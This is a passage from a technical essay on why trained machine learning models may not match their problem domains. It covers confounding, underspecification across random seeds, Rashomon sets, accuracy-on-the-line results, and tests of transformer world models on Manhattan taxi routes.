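The recorded variables have the same distribution in both worlds. A learning method that receives only those records must therefore return the same predictor in both, even though sending asthmatics home is safe in one and deadly in the other. As with a wrong label, more records only make the estimate of 5% more precise. Only different data or outside knowledge can distinguish the two worlds.

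In other cases the records contain the necessary information, but extracting it may take too much computation. Michael (2007), in *On the Learnability of Causal Domains*, considers a learner that observes its environment before an action and again once everything has settled, but misses the steps in between. Someone who presses a light switch, for example, sees the light come on but not the current flowing or the filament heating up. In Michael's model, the environment's state is a list of facts, each true or false. Causal laws of the form "if these facts are true, that one becomes true" change the state step by step until it is stable.

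He makes the task easy in many ways. The laws are fixed and deterministic, and the learner sees the whole of the first and last states without error. All the laws except one are *monotone*, which means that their conditions and effects are always that something is true, never that it is false. The environment also meets one of two further restrictions:

- Each law has at most two conditions, and the number of hidden steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts.
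- The number of hidden steps stays below a fixed limit, however many facts there are.

The learner may build any kind of model that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and it may experiment by setting some of the facts itself. It only has to be right slightly more often than a coin toss about whether a given last state follows from a given first state.

Even so, Michael proves that no efficient method can learn every environment of this kind if factoring certain products of two large primes is hard. The proof translates each gate of a digital circuit into a few causal laws, so a method that could learn the environment could also learn the circuit. Earlier work had shown that learning such circuits would make factoring easy. The security of the RSA encryption system depends on factoring being hard, so few people expect the assumption to be false. The second restriction requires a stronger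 version of the assumption, which is less certain.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so many real environments may be easier, and Michael says that only experiments can show how many. The theorem shows that a learner cannot count on extracting the information it needs in a reasonable time, whereas in the asthma example the information was missing. With exponential time, a learner could observe every possible change of state and remember the results. Michael suggests that people could program some basic knowledge into the learner instead.

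### What helps, and what each remedy assumes

The most direct remedy is to record the missing variable. If *U* is a confounder and *T* a treatment, researchers can compare treated and untreated patients with the same value of *U*, then average over the population:

$$P(Y \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_u P(Y \mid T=t, U=u)\,P(U=u).$$

This assumes that no other confounder remains and that every kind of patient includes some who had the treatment and some who did not. The invented hospital does not meet the second condition. If it added a column for intensive care, its doctors could see why so few asthmatics died, but they still could not estimate the risk for asthmatics sent home, because the records included none.

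Specifying a problem domain assumes that someone knows which variables to record. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* removed several known confounders from COVID-19 X-ray data by avoiding large age differences between groups, leaving out images taken from low-resolution documents, and cropping the images to the lungs. The networks could still use differences between the data sources to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia.

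An easy check is to test whether background details alone predict the outcome. Zech and colleagues did this with the hospital, and *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* did it with the brand, software version and location of heart-monitoring machines. If such details predict heart attacks well, a network may be able to use them too.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three methods for finding unlabelled subgroups. Experts can list the important subgroups before testing, but they will miss any they don't think of. Experts can also study the predictor's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but rare subgroups are easy to overlook. Or a program can group similar cases and look for groups with many errors. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of cases had drains in a group with many errors, compared with 84% in a group with few.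 The program did not work for metal implants in X-rays of bones, where the figures were 29% and 26%. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) cautions that the groups usually come from a network's internal representation, and that training tends to make networks discard irrelevant variation, including the differences in image quality that an auditor may be looking for.

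Experiments do not require anyone to identify the hidden variable. If doctors assign treatment at random, differences between the groups can come only from the treatment or from chance. This assumes that the patients in the trial follow their assigned treatment and resemble later patients. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care in this way is usually unethical. If the invented hospital sent 100 asthmatics home for an experiment, about 15 more would die than in intensive care. The wholesaler can experiment by leaving the ice out of 100 crates, which would lose only some pears.

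Experiments on the predictor put no patients at risk. *RoentMod* is a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy X-ray. When it added one disease, existing models also raised their predictions for other diseases. Such experiments can show what a model responds to, provided that the program adds only the intended signs, but they cannot show what would happen to patients who went home.

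Data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, can sometimes stand in for an experiment. Suppose a second hospital has intensive care beds for only half of its asthmatics and chooses them by lottery. Their death rate there would be 12.5% instead of 5%, so something other than asthma must affect the rate. Learning methods can use such differences by looking for a representation φ(X) of the inputs for which

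$$P(Y \mid \varphi(X), E=e)$$

is the same in every environment *e*. The assumption is that the environments differ in the misleading relation but share the one that matters. If every hospital sends its asthmatics to intensive care, the false relation is just as stable as a true one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network relying on chest drains might generalise well to other hospitals for this reason and still be of little use to doctors.

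Pooling the data is not enough either, as the network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images shows. Researchers have to record the source of each image and either balance disease rates across sources or train the model to ignore the source. It is not yet clear how much such training helps large models already trained on images from many laboratories. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* describes the evidence as mixed and treats the two approaches as complementary.

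Data from another hospital can also be used only for testing. A drop in performance on that data reveals a problem but does not identify the cause. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that its models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

When none of these is possible, researchers can calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. Suppose crates from warm trips come back twice as often as other crates. Let *a* be how many times as common overripe fruit is on warm trips as on cool ones, and *b* how many times overripeness multiplies the chance of a return. A standard result in epidemiology is that such a confounder can inflate the ratio of returns by a factor of at most

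$$\frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

If *a* and *b* are equal, both must be at least 3.4 to account for the whole doubling. If the growers know that *a* is at most 1.5, the factor stays below 1.5 however large *b* is. Warm crates would then still come back at least 1.33 times as often after allowing for ripeness.

The calculation assumes that someone who knows the domain can put a limit on *a* or *b*. It gives a range rather than a corrected prediction, and this formula does not cover selection. It would not help with the invented hospital, where all the asthmatics and none of the other patients received intensive care, so there is no useful limit on how unevenly care was distributed.

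### When prediction is enough

Many practitioners would object that correlations are sufficient for prediction, and they are often right. In the pneumonia data, asthma was associated with a lower death rate, and a model without it would be less accurate for patients who receive the usual care. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer setting aside money wants to know what will happen under the usual care.

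The objection holds under two conditions. The cases in use must come from the same distribution as the training data, which includes the hidden factors and people's usual ways of dealing with them. And the decision must not alter the outcome that the model predicts, so that for any available action *a*,

$$P(Y \mid X, do(a)) = P(Y \mid X).$$

Taking an umbrella meets this condition because it does not affect the rain. Setting money aside also meets it, but an insurer's use of the score to decide whose intensive care to pay for does not.

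Even when both conditions hold, the average score may be for the wrong task. Doctors at Mount Sinai already know which hospital they are in, so the relevant AUC for them is 0.805, not 0.931. A network that relies on drains could be good at finding pneumothorax cases in an archive of old X-rays, but in an emergency department, where new patients do not yet have drains, it would miss many who need one.

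## Underspecification: many models that pass the same test

Any predictor that was accurate on the pneumonia records would have made the same mistake about asthma. In other cases, many predictors fit the records equally well, but only some are right for the intended use, and chance during training determines which one the developer gets.

The wholesaler's tied thresholds of 6, 7 and 8 hours are a small example of underspecification. If his lorries keep every crate warm for either at most five hours or at least eight, the three rules agree on every crate in the training distribution, and more records from it will not distinguish them. The choice matters only once a new route keeps crates warm for six or seven hours.

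### What the term means

Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues call this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They apply the word to a *pipeline*, which the 2022 journal version defines as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on the held-out test. With *R*(*f*) for the expected loss over the training distribution, as before, and ε for a small tolerance, these predictors belong to the set

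$$\mathcal{F}^* = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon \Big\},$$

where 𝓕 is the class of candidates. A good held-out score is evidence that a predictor is in 𝓕\*, but it does not show which member it is. This matters if the members differ in something that people require. In D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, underspecification is the gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces.

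Overfitting is a different problem from underspecification. An overfitted predictor does badly on held-out examples, so it is not in 𝓕\*, and more examples from the same distribution usually help.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from *structural failure*, where the best predictor for the training distribution is wrong for the intended use. The asthma rule is a structural failure, because a predictor that treated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse on the hospital's records. To repair it, the developer has to change the data or the label, or accept a lower score. If a pipeline is merely underspecified, 𝓕\* contains predictors that meet the requirement, and the developer could use one without losing any accuracy, but she has no way to pick it out.

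### An epidemic with two futures

An example from epidemiology needs no neural network. The SIR model divides a population of *N* people into those who are susceptible (*S*), infected (*I*) and recovered. Its main equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \frac{I}{D}.$$

Here β is the number of people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, *S* is almost equal to *N*, so the second equation becomes

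$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I.$$

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts reveal this difference, but not β or *D* separately. Two very different diseases can therefore look the same:

| | Short illness | Long illness |
|---|---|---|
| β, infections per day | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| *D*, days infectious | 5 | 20 |
| Early growth per day, β − 1/*D* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
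| Reproduction number, β*D* | 1.5 | 3 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 6% | 30% |

The reproduction number, *R*<sub>0</sub>, is the number of people one case infects over the whole illness if everyone else is susceptible. The last row follows from *R*<sub>0</sub>, because the model's peak is 1 − (1 + ln *R*<sub>0</sub>)/*R*<sub>0</sub>.

In a city of a million people that starts with 100 infections, both versions predict about 2,000 infected people after 30 days. At the peak, one predicts 63,000 and the other 300,000. A held-out test on some of the early days would give them practically the same score. The pair of values a fitting program returns may depend only on the values it started from.

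More case counts from the same early weeks would hardly help, but a few doctors who recorded how long their patients stayed infectious could settle the question. If *D* is 5, β must be 0.3. Assuming that the SIR model describes the epidemic, 𝓕\* already contained the right forecast. But if people start to stay at home, β changes and every forecast with a constant β will be wrong, which would be a structural failure.

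### Retraining with a different seed

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in real pipelines by running each one many times and changing only the *random seed*, a number that determines arbitrary details such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, random selection of the images could account for a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points.

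Pixelation also cut the average accuracy to about 20%. All 50 networks shared most of that fall, so the seed does not explain it. Underspecification accounts for the differences between the networks, which are much smaller than the shared fall.

D'Amour and Heller show that a network that performed well on images with one kind of damage did not necessarily perform well on images with another, where the damage was a change in contrast, motion blur or brightness. Much larger networks, first trained on 300 million images, varied in a similar way when only the random seed for their final training differed.

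Two medical pipelines gave similar results. One detected eye disease in retinal photographs. Its predictors did about equally well on images from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on a camera type absent from the training data. The other recognised skin conditions. Its overall accuracy was stable across random seeds, but its accuracy for particular skin types varied.

The genetic experiment varied the choice of genetic markers instead of the seed. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so any of several neighbours can serve as the marker for a stretch of DNA. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that used different markers and ranked them by accuracy, first in the population that supplied the training data and then in another. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.135,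 where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The scores were almost equally accurate in the first population, so their order there was largely due to chance, and choosing the most accurate score was little better than choosing at random for the second population.

They also fine-tuned the language model BERT (trained it further for a particular task) 100 times. How much the resulting models relied on associations between gender and occupation depended on the random seed. Models that predicted kidney injury differed in how much they relied on the patient's physiology versus hospital routine, such as which tests doctors had ordered and when.

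### Three kinds of stress test

The pixelated images and the unfamiliar camera are *stress tests*, which check a particular requirement that the held-out test does not. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds.

A *stratified* test divides the examples into groups and scores each one separately, as with the skin types. A *shifted* test draws its examples from a different distribution, such as photographs from a new camera. In a *contrastive* test, engineers change one thing about an input and compare the two outputs. For example, they might replace "he" with "she" in a sentence about a surgeon and check that the answer stays the same. A written specification can include this kind of invariance.

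Each kind of test can reveal that a predictor is bad, but to find out whether the pipeline is underspecified, developers have to test several predictors from it. If all of them fail in the same way, the cause is probably structural, or the task may be too hard for this kind of predictor. If some pass and others fail despite having equal held-out scores, then a predictor can pass without losing accuracy, and the pipeline does not require it to. A failing predictor would look the same in both cases, so a developer who tested only that one could not tell whether to collect new data or choose more carefully among the predictors she can already get.

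Agreement between seeds does not prove that the data determined the answer, because changing the seed explores only part of 𝓕\*. A program that always takes the smallest of the tied thresholds will return 6 hours every time the wholesaler runs it, although nothing in his records favours 6 over 8. Neural networks trained with different seeds may likewise agree because they share an architecture.

Developers can use a stress test to select a predictor. If the pixelation scores of the 50 networks follow a bell curve, the best network should score about 5 points above the average. But that network may be no better than average on blurred images. As with any test set used for selection, the developers also need fresh examples to score the network they select.

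Averaging the outputs of many networks, another common remedy, makes the result more stable but does not supply the missing information. Averaging the two epidemic forecasts, for example, gives a peak of about 18%, which is wrong for both diseases.

### Rashomon sets and conflicting predictions

Long before deep learning, statisticians noticed that many models can fit the same data equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. A *Rashomon set* contains every model in a class whose loss is within ε of the lowest, so it is essentially 𝓕\*.

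Researchers who study Rashomon sets often examine how differently the models in a set explain the data. One credit model may rely on income and another on length of employment, in which case neither model is good evidence that the input it relies on is the one that matters. *Predictive multiplicity* is the related problem that equally accurate models make different predictions for the same person. Two yes-or-no predictors that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on up to 10% of cases. A bank with 10,000 applicants could then have 1,000 whose loan depends on which predictor it happened to train.

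This can happen even if the applicants come from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with a predictor's use outside that distribution, because its average performance may then change too. They also study the predictors that ordinary pipelines return, whereas a Rashomon set may include many that no training algorithm would find.

### Why accuracy often carries over

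There is a good deal of evidence that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under new conditions better than the discussion above suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a different one. They applied the probit function Φ<sup>−1</sup>, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, to both axes so that differences near 0% and 100% would not be compressed.

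For many changes of distribution, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation that the line explains:

| Trained on | Tested on | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | A new collection made in the same way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | A new collection made in the same way | 0.996 |
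| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |

The line was usually below the diagonal, so accuracy fell, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training it longer or giving it more examples moved it along the line. On this evidence, a developer who wants good performance on next year's satellite images should mostly try to improve her ordinary held-out score.

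The result has exceptions. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on tissue samples from a hospital outside the training data. Much of this variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so the seed alone did not cause it. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also broke the pattern, with an *R*² of 0.44. *R*² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

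Both findings can be true because they concern different comparisons. Miller and colleagues compared good models with bad ones, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were equally good. Suppose the held-out accuracies of a large collection of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and accuracy on new data follows a line of slope 1 with a standard deviation of 1 point around it. *R*² is then 100/101, or 0.99. But among models with the same held-out accuracy, accuracy on the new data still has a standard deviation of 1 point, ten times the spread of the 50 ResNets on ordinary images. A plot of the whole collection would show an almost perfect line, but held-out accuracy would not help a developer choose between top models that scored the same on it.

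The type of change matters as well. Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a model separates two clouds of points in *d* dimensions with a flat boundary. The change multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width σ by γ, and moves their centres by an amount β in a random direction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left| \Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) \right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

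With α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the line predicts that a model with 80% accuracy will have 72% accuracy after the change. With 100,000 dimensions, the bound allows a deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. With 10 dimensions, the new accuracy could be anywhere from 56% to 85%. In a space of many dimensions, a random shift is almost always nearly parallel to the model's decision boundary, so it barely affects the predictions.

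The proof requires the direction to be independent of the models. If an adversary chooses the direction after seeing the models, the line can disappear. Stress tests fall between these two cases, because engineers pick a change they suspect some predictors will handle badly. A new collection of similar photographs is closer to the random push.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a worse exception. If models memorise wrong labels and the data contain irrelevant features, the relation can nearly reverse, so that models with better held-out accuracy do worse in new conditions. *Agreement-on-the-Line* offers developers a check that needs no new labels, because wherever the accuracies of neural networks form a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree also form a line. Developers most need a warning when groups in the data go with strong misleading correlations, such as those between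 hospitals and disease, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for predicting performance in new conditions fail in these cases.

Nor can one stress test necessarily stand in for another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other datasets during training. They first predicted each score from the model's accuracy on its own kind of data, and then correlated what was left over:

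$$\rho^{1,2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^1, e^2),$$

where *e*<sup>1</sup> and *e*<sup>2</sup> are the differences between the actual and predicted scores on two of the datasets. If some checkpoints were more robust in general, these correlations should be positive. Some were strongly positive and others negative, and the same two datasets could go together for one model and against each other for another. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7%, equivalent to guessing, on another. The study covers one task and at most 128 training examples per model, so other tasks may show a clearer pattern.

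### What a small lead is worth

Medical imaging papers regularly report that a new method beats an old one by a point or two. Such a lead may mean very little if retraining the same method can move its score by as much. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) calculate how much such a lead means once this variation is taken into account.

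They start from an earlier analysis, which estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers had more than a 5% chance of naming the wrong winner. (Segmentation means outlining an organ or tumour in an image.) That analysis allowed for the luck of which patients were in the test set, but not for the seed. For segmentation, Sanchez and colleagues add the missing variation to the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B:

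$$SE^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 s_A s_B r}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

Here *n* is the number of test images, *s* is how much a method's score varies from image to image, *r* is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation from seed to seed. From studies that had trained the same model repeatedly, they take δ to be 0.01, or one point on a scale of 100. With their values of *s* = 0.197 and *r* = 0.67, the formula gives the lead a method needs for its chance of being a false winner to fall to 5%:

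| Test images | Lead needed, ignoring the seed | Lead needed, with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

Larger test sets shrink only the first term of the formula, so even with unlimited test images, a one-point lead would have about a 24% chance of favoring the wrong method. In the classification simulations, the risk of favoring the wrong method was above 5% for leads of up to 6 points when the test set had fewer than 300 cases.

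The remedy is to train each method several times. With five runs of each and a very large test set, a lead of about one point would be enough, because averaging divides the δ² terms by five. Combining several networks into one predictor also helps, and in one study of cancer in lymph nodes it reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.024 to 0.005.

The seriousness of the problem depends on the claim. A hospital buying one trained network needs to know whether that network is better than its present one, and the scores of networks it did not buy are irrelevant. The seed matters when a paper recommends a *method*, because readers will have to train their own networks. Sanchez and colleagues took their value of δ from datasets with only a few hundred cases. They expect less variation with larger datasets, so their value may overstate the risk for those, although the variation could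 still be large for particular groups of patients.

### Large models

Even with more data and computing power, training runs may not all end up in the same place. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word predictions differed between language models trained identically except for the random seed. The models first grew more alike, then diverged. The larger models then slowly converged again, at a rate that increased with size, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so average scores may not show how stable a model's knowledge of unusual matters is.

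Results from 2026 for larger models are mixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had very similar average scores over a set of tasks (54.3, 54.0 and 54.5). The benefit of an extra first stage of training on artificial data was also steady, at 1.7 to 1.9 points. But the effect of that stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either that it helped or that it hurt.

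*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports and corrects a false conclusion about the effect of training set size. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on training sets of four sizes, and its mistakes on 1,000 test items fell from 49 to 35 as the training set grew. When they repeated the experiment with three new seeds, the average was about 40 mistakes at every size. About 6% of the items switched between right and wrong depending on the seed. All nine new runs at the three larger sizes got the same 18 items wrong. Those items may be hard or wrongly labelled, and further seeds are unlikely to help.

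*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters and found that scores varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or the training recipe. The variation between seeds was also roughly twice the 3.4-point margin of error from using only 1,000 test items. However, the paper used only three seeds, and if the scores follow a bell curve, their true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

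In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) used small models because large ones are too expensive to train hundreds of times. They trained 278 language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. The final losses were all within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new examples of this kind, the typical model was right 89% of the time. On examples that mixed the two regions, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

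Picking the models with the lowest loss would not have helped much. Fifteen of the 278 models reached 30% on the mixed examples, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Reusing a starting point that had done well would not have helped either, because its advantage did not carry over when the examples came in a different order.

In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park fed the cities' true coordinates into the network during training. Accuracy on the mixed examples rose from 17% to 90%, but it stayed at 17% when the coordinates were shuffled among the cities. They also trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Imitating its outputs made no difference, but imitating its internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%.

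## Whether a trained model corresponds to its problem domain

Yang and Park's imitation experiment shows that what happens inside a predictor can affect its reliability. This raises the question of whether a trained model's internals correspond to anything in its problem domain, and how anyone could find out.

### Models with meaningful parts

Epidemiologists defined the symbols in the SIR model when they wrote the equations, before fitting any data. *D* stands for how long people stay infectious and β for how fast they infect others. The equations may still be wrong, but people can check and change them one part at a time. If people start staying home, for example, an epidemiologist knows to lower β and leave *D* as it is.

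The developers of a neural network decide only what the inputs and outputs stand for. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, and the output the probability of pneumonia. Nobody gives a meaning to the numbers in between, and their positions are arbitrary. A small network with *k* internal units calculates

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x),$$

where σ is a fixed function and training sets the numbers *a* and *w*. Putting the units in a different order changes no output, so a network with ten units has more than 3.6 million equivalent versions. It makes no sense to ask what "unit 3" means without studying the particular network.

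Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, describes two kinds of representation that Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish. In *elementwise* representation, each part of a model stands for something, as β does. In *holistic* representation, people can learn about the world only from the behaviour of the whole model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend studying networks holistically.

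For example, suppose the fruit wholesaler has a network that uses dozens of inputs to predict returned crates. He can average its predictions over all crates with *h* warm hours. If the network's output is close to the true probability of a return for each set of inputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid H = h] \approx P(\text{return} \mid H = h),$$

so the average tells him how often such crates come back, although no single weight does. It does not tell him what would happen if he cooled the lorry.

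### What training can establish

The case for doubting that a trained model matches its domain can be set out in premises:

1. Training selects a model by how well its outputs agree with the labels on sampled cases.
2. Many internal structures produce the same agreement.
3. Some of these structures follow what produces the outcomes in the domain, and others do not.
4. Therefore, good agreement alone does not establish that a trained model follows what produces the outcomes.

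Underspecification supports the second premise. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example, a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. On a test of single moves, it would score almost as well as a program that tracks the whole game.

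*Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) makes a similar point about Walrus, a large model that predicts the behaviour of fluids and other continuous materials. The training loss only weakly constrains the structure of the model's internal representations, so any consistent structure in them is notable.

A trained model may match the structure of its problem domain, but its test score alone is not enough to show that it does. Testing more varied cases rules out more of the alternative structures, and the learning method's inductive bias may favour the right one.

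### Link uncertainty

The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents. As Oh explains her view, people can learn about the world from a model whose workings they do not fully understand, if they have enough of this evidence. Sullivan distinguishes questions about how the model works, how a phenomenon could come about, and how it actually comes about. For example, a model may suggest that lung disease could be detectable from some pattern in a scan, but only further evidence about lungs can show that the pattern really comes from the disease. On this view, link uncertainty limits understanding more than the model's opacity does.

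A case that Ratti and Zuchowski describe supports her. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that a machine learning system could identify cancer from traces of microbial DNA in tissue samples with 95% to 100% accuracy. They had found characteristic microbes for 32 types of cancer. But they had classified 7.2% of the DNA fragments as non-human because these did not match a standard human genome well. Tumour DNA contains many mutations, so human fragments can match badly too. Databases of microbial DNA also contain many human sequences mislabelled as microbial.

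Gihawi and colleagues showed in 2023 that these errors invalidated the result. Some of the supposed cancer microbes had never been found in people, and some live only in extreme environments. Tracing every calculation in the classifier would have shown which sequences it relied on, but recognising that the sequences were human required knowledge of tumours and DNA databases.

However, opacity and link uncertainty are partly connected. Grote and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Once researchers knew this, they could see that the link was bad without further experiments. Looking inside a model can thus show which link to check, but the tools for doing so can also be misleading. Grote and colleagues cite studies in which leading explanation methods disagreed with each other or were vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

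### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Street maps allow a more direct test because the correct structure is known. Vafa, Chen and colleagues combined pick-up and drop-off points from New York taxi records with a map of Manhattan that had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction without access to the map.

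One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

Researchers call an internal representation of a domain's states and rules a *world model*. In this case, the state *q* consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Let *L*(*q*) be the set of legal continuations from *q*, and let *L*<sub>m</sub>(*s*) be the set that the model accepts after a route *s*, by giving every step a probability above 1%. Vafa and colleagues count the map as recovered if

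$$L_m(s) = L(q) \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and every route } s \text{ that leads to it}.$$

The *compression* test compares two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. The model should accept the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test compares routes that lead to different states. If a continuation is legal from only one of those states, the model should accept it only after the route that leads there.

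| Training routes | Legal next direction | Intersection identifiable from the model's activity | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with changed lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded. The first model also found the true shortest route in 97% of new cases, so by the usual measures it had learned to navigate Manhattan.

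The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only if a route required it. The map from the random-walk model contained streets that supposedly led north-west but ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors did not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

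Finally, they forced the taxi to make detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen direction with a random legal one. With a 1% chance of this at each step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 steps, so at the 1% setting only about a third of routes would include a detour. Nearly a third of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid. The random-walk model did much better and still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three steps in four were detours.

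### A faithful map behind the bad routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reached a different conclusion by searching the random-walk model's internal activity for patterns that correspond to particular intersections. At one layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

A pattern can be present without affecting the output, so the researchers also tested the effect of changing it. They replaced the taxi's encoded position with that of an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the model's next move would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. To check for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the model a direction, and recorded which other intersection's pattern grew most. That intersection was the correct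 neighbour for 76.6% of the streets, and the correct neighbour was among the top five for 93.3%.

If the model contains a good map, its illegal moves need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues found that the model represents thousands of intersections in a small set of shared dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the model may choose a direction that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's. This happened especially late in a ride when the destination was still far away, a rare situation in training. Training rides started 9 moves from their destinations, compared with a median of 32 in the map test. In one common type of failure, removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 80%.

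Their results also cast doubt on the compression test. They found that the model had encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. Moving the destination farther away lowered the compression score from 0.98 to 0.17, although the encoded position was still almost always correct. The score therefore partly measures how hard the remaining route is.

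This is good evidence that the strange map drawn from the random-walk model's routes did not show the model's internal map. It does not vindicate the other models, which had much lower distinction scores and broke down after few detours. Obtaining this evidence also required the true map of Manhattan, so researchers who do not know the structure of their domain cannot look for it in this way.

The distinction affects what a developer needs to repair, though it may not matter to a passenger, because a taxi that loses its place on a perfect map still goes the wrong way. *World Modeling in Transformers* suggests work on how the model tracks its position. Changing the training objective may also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a more consistent map and a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi task, although the doubts about the compression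 score apply here too.

### Planets and their forces

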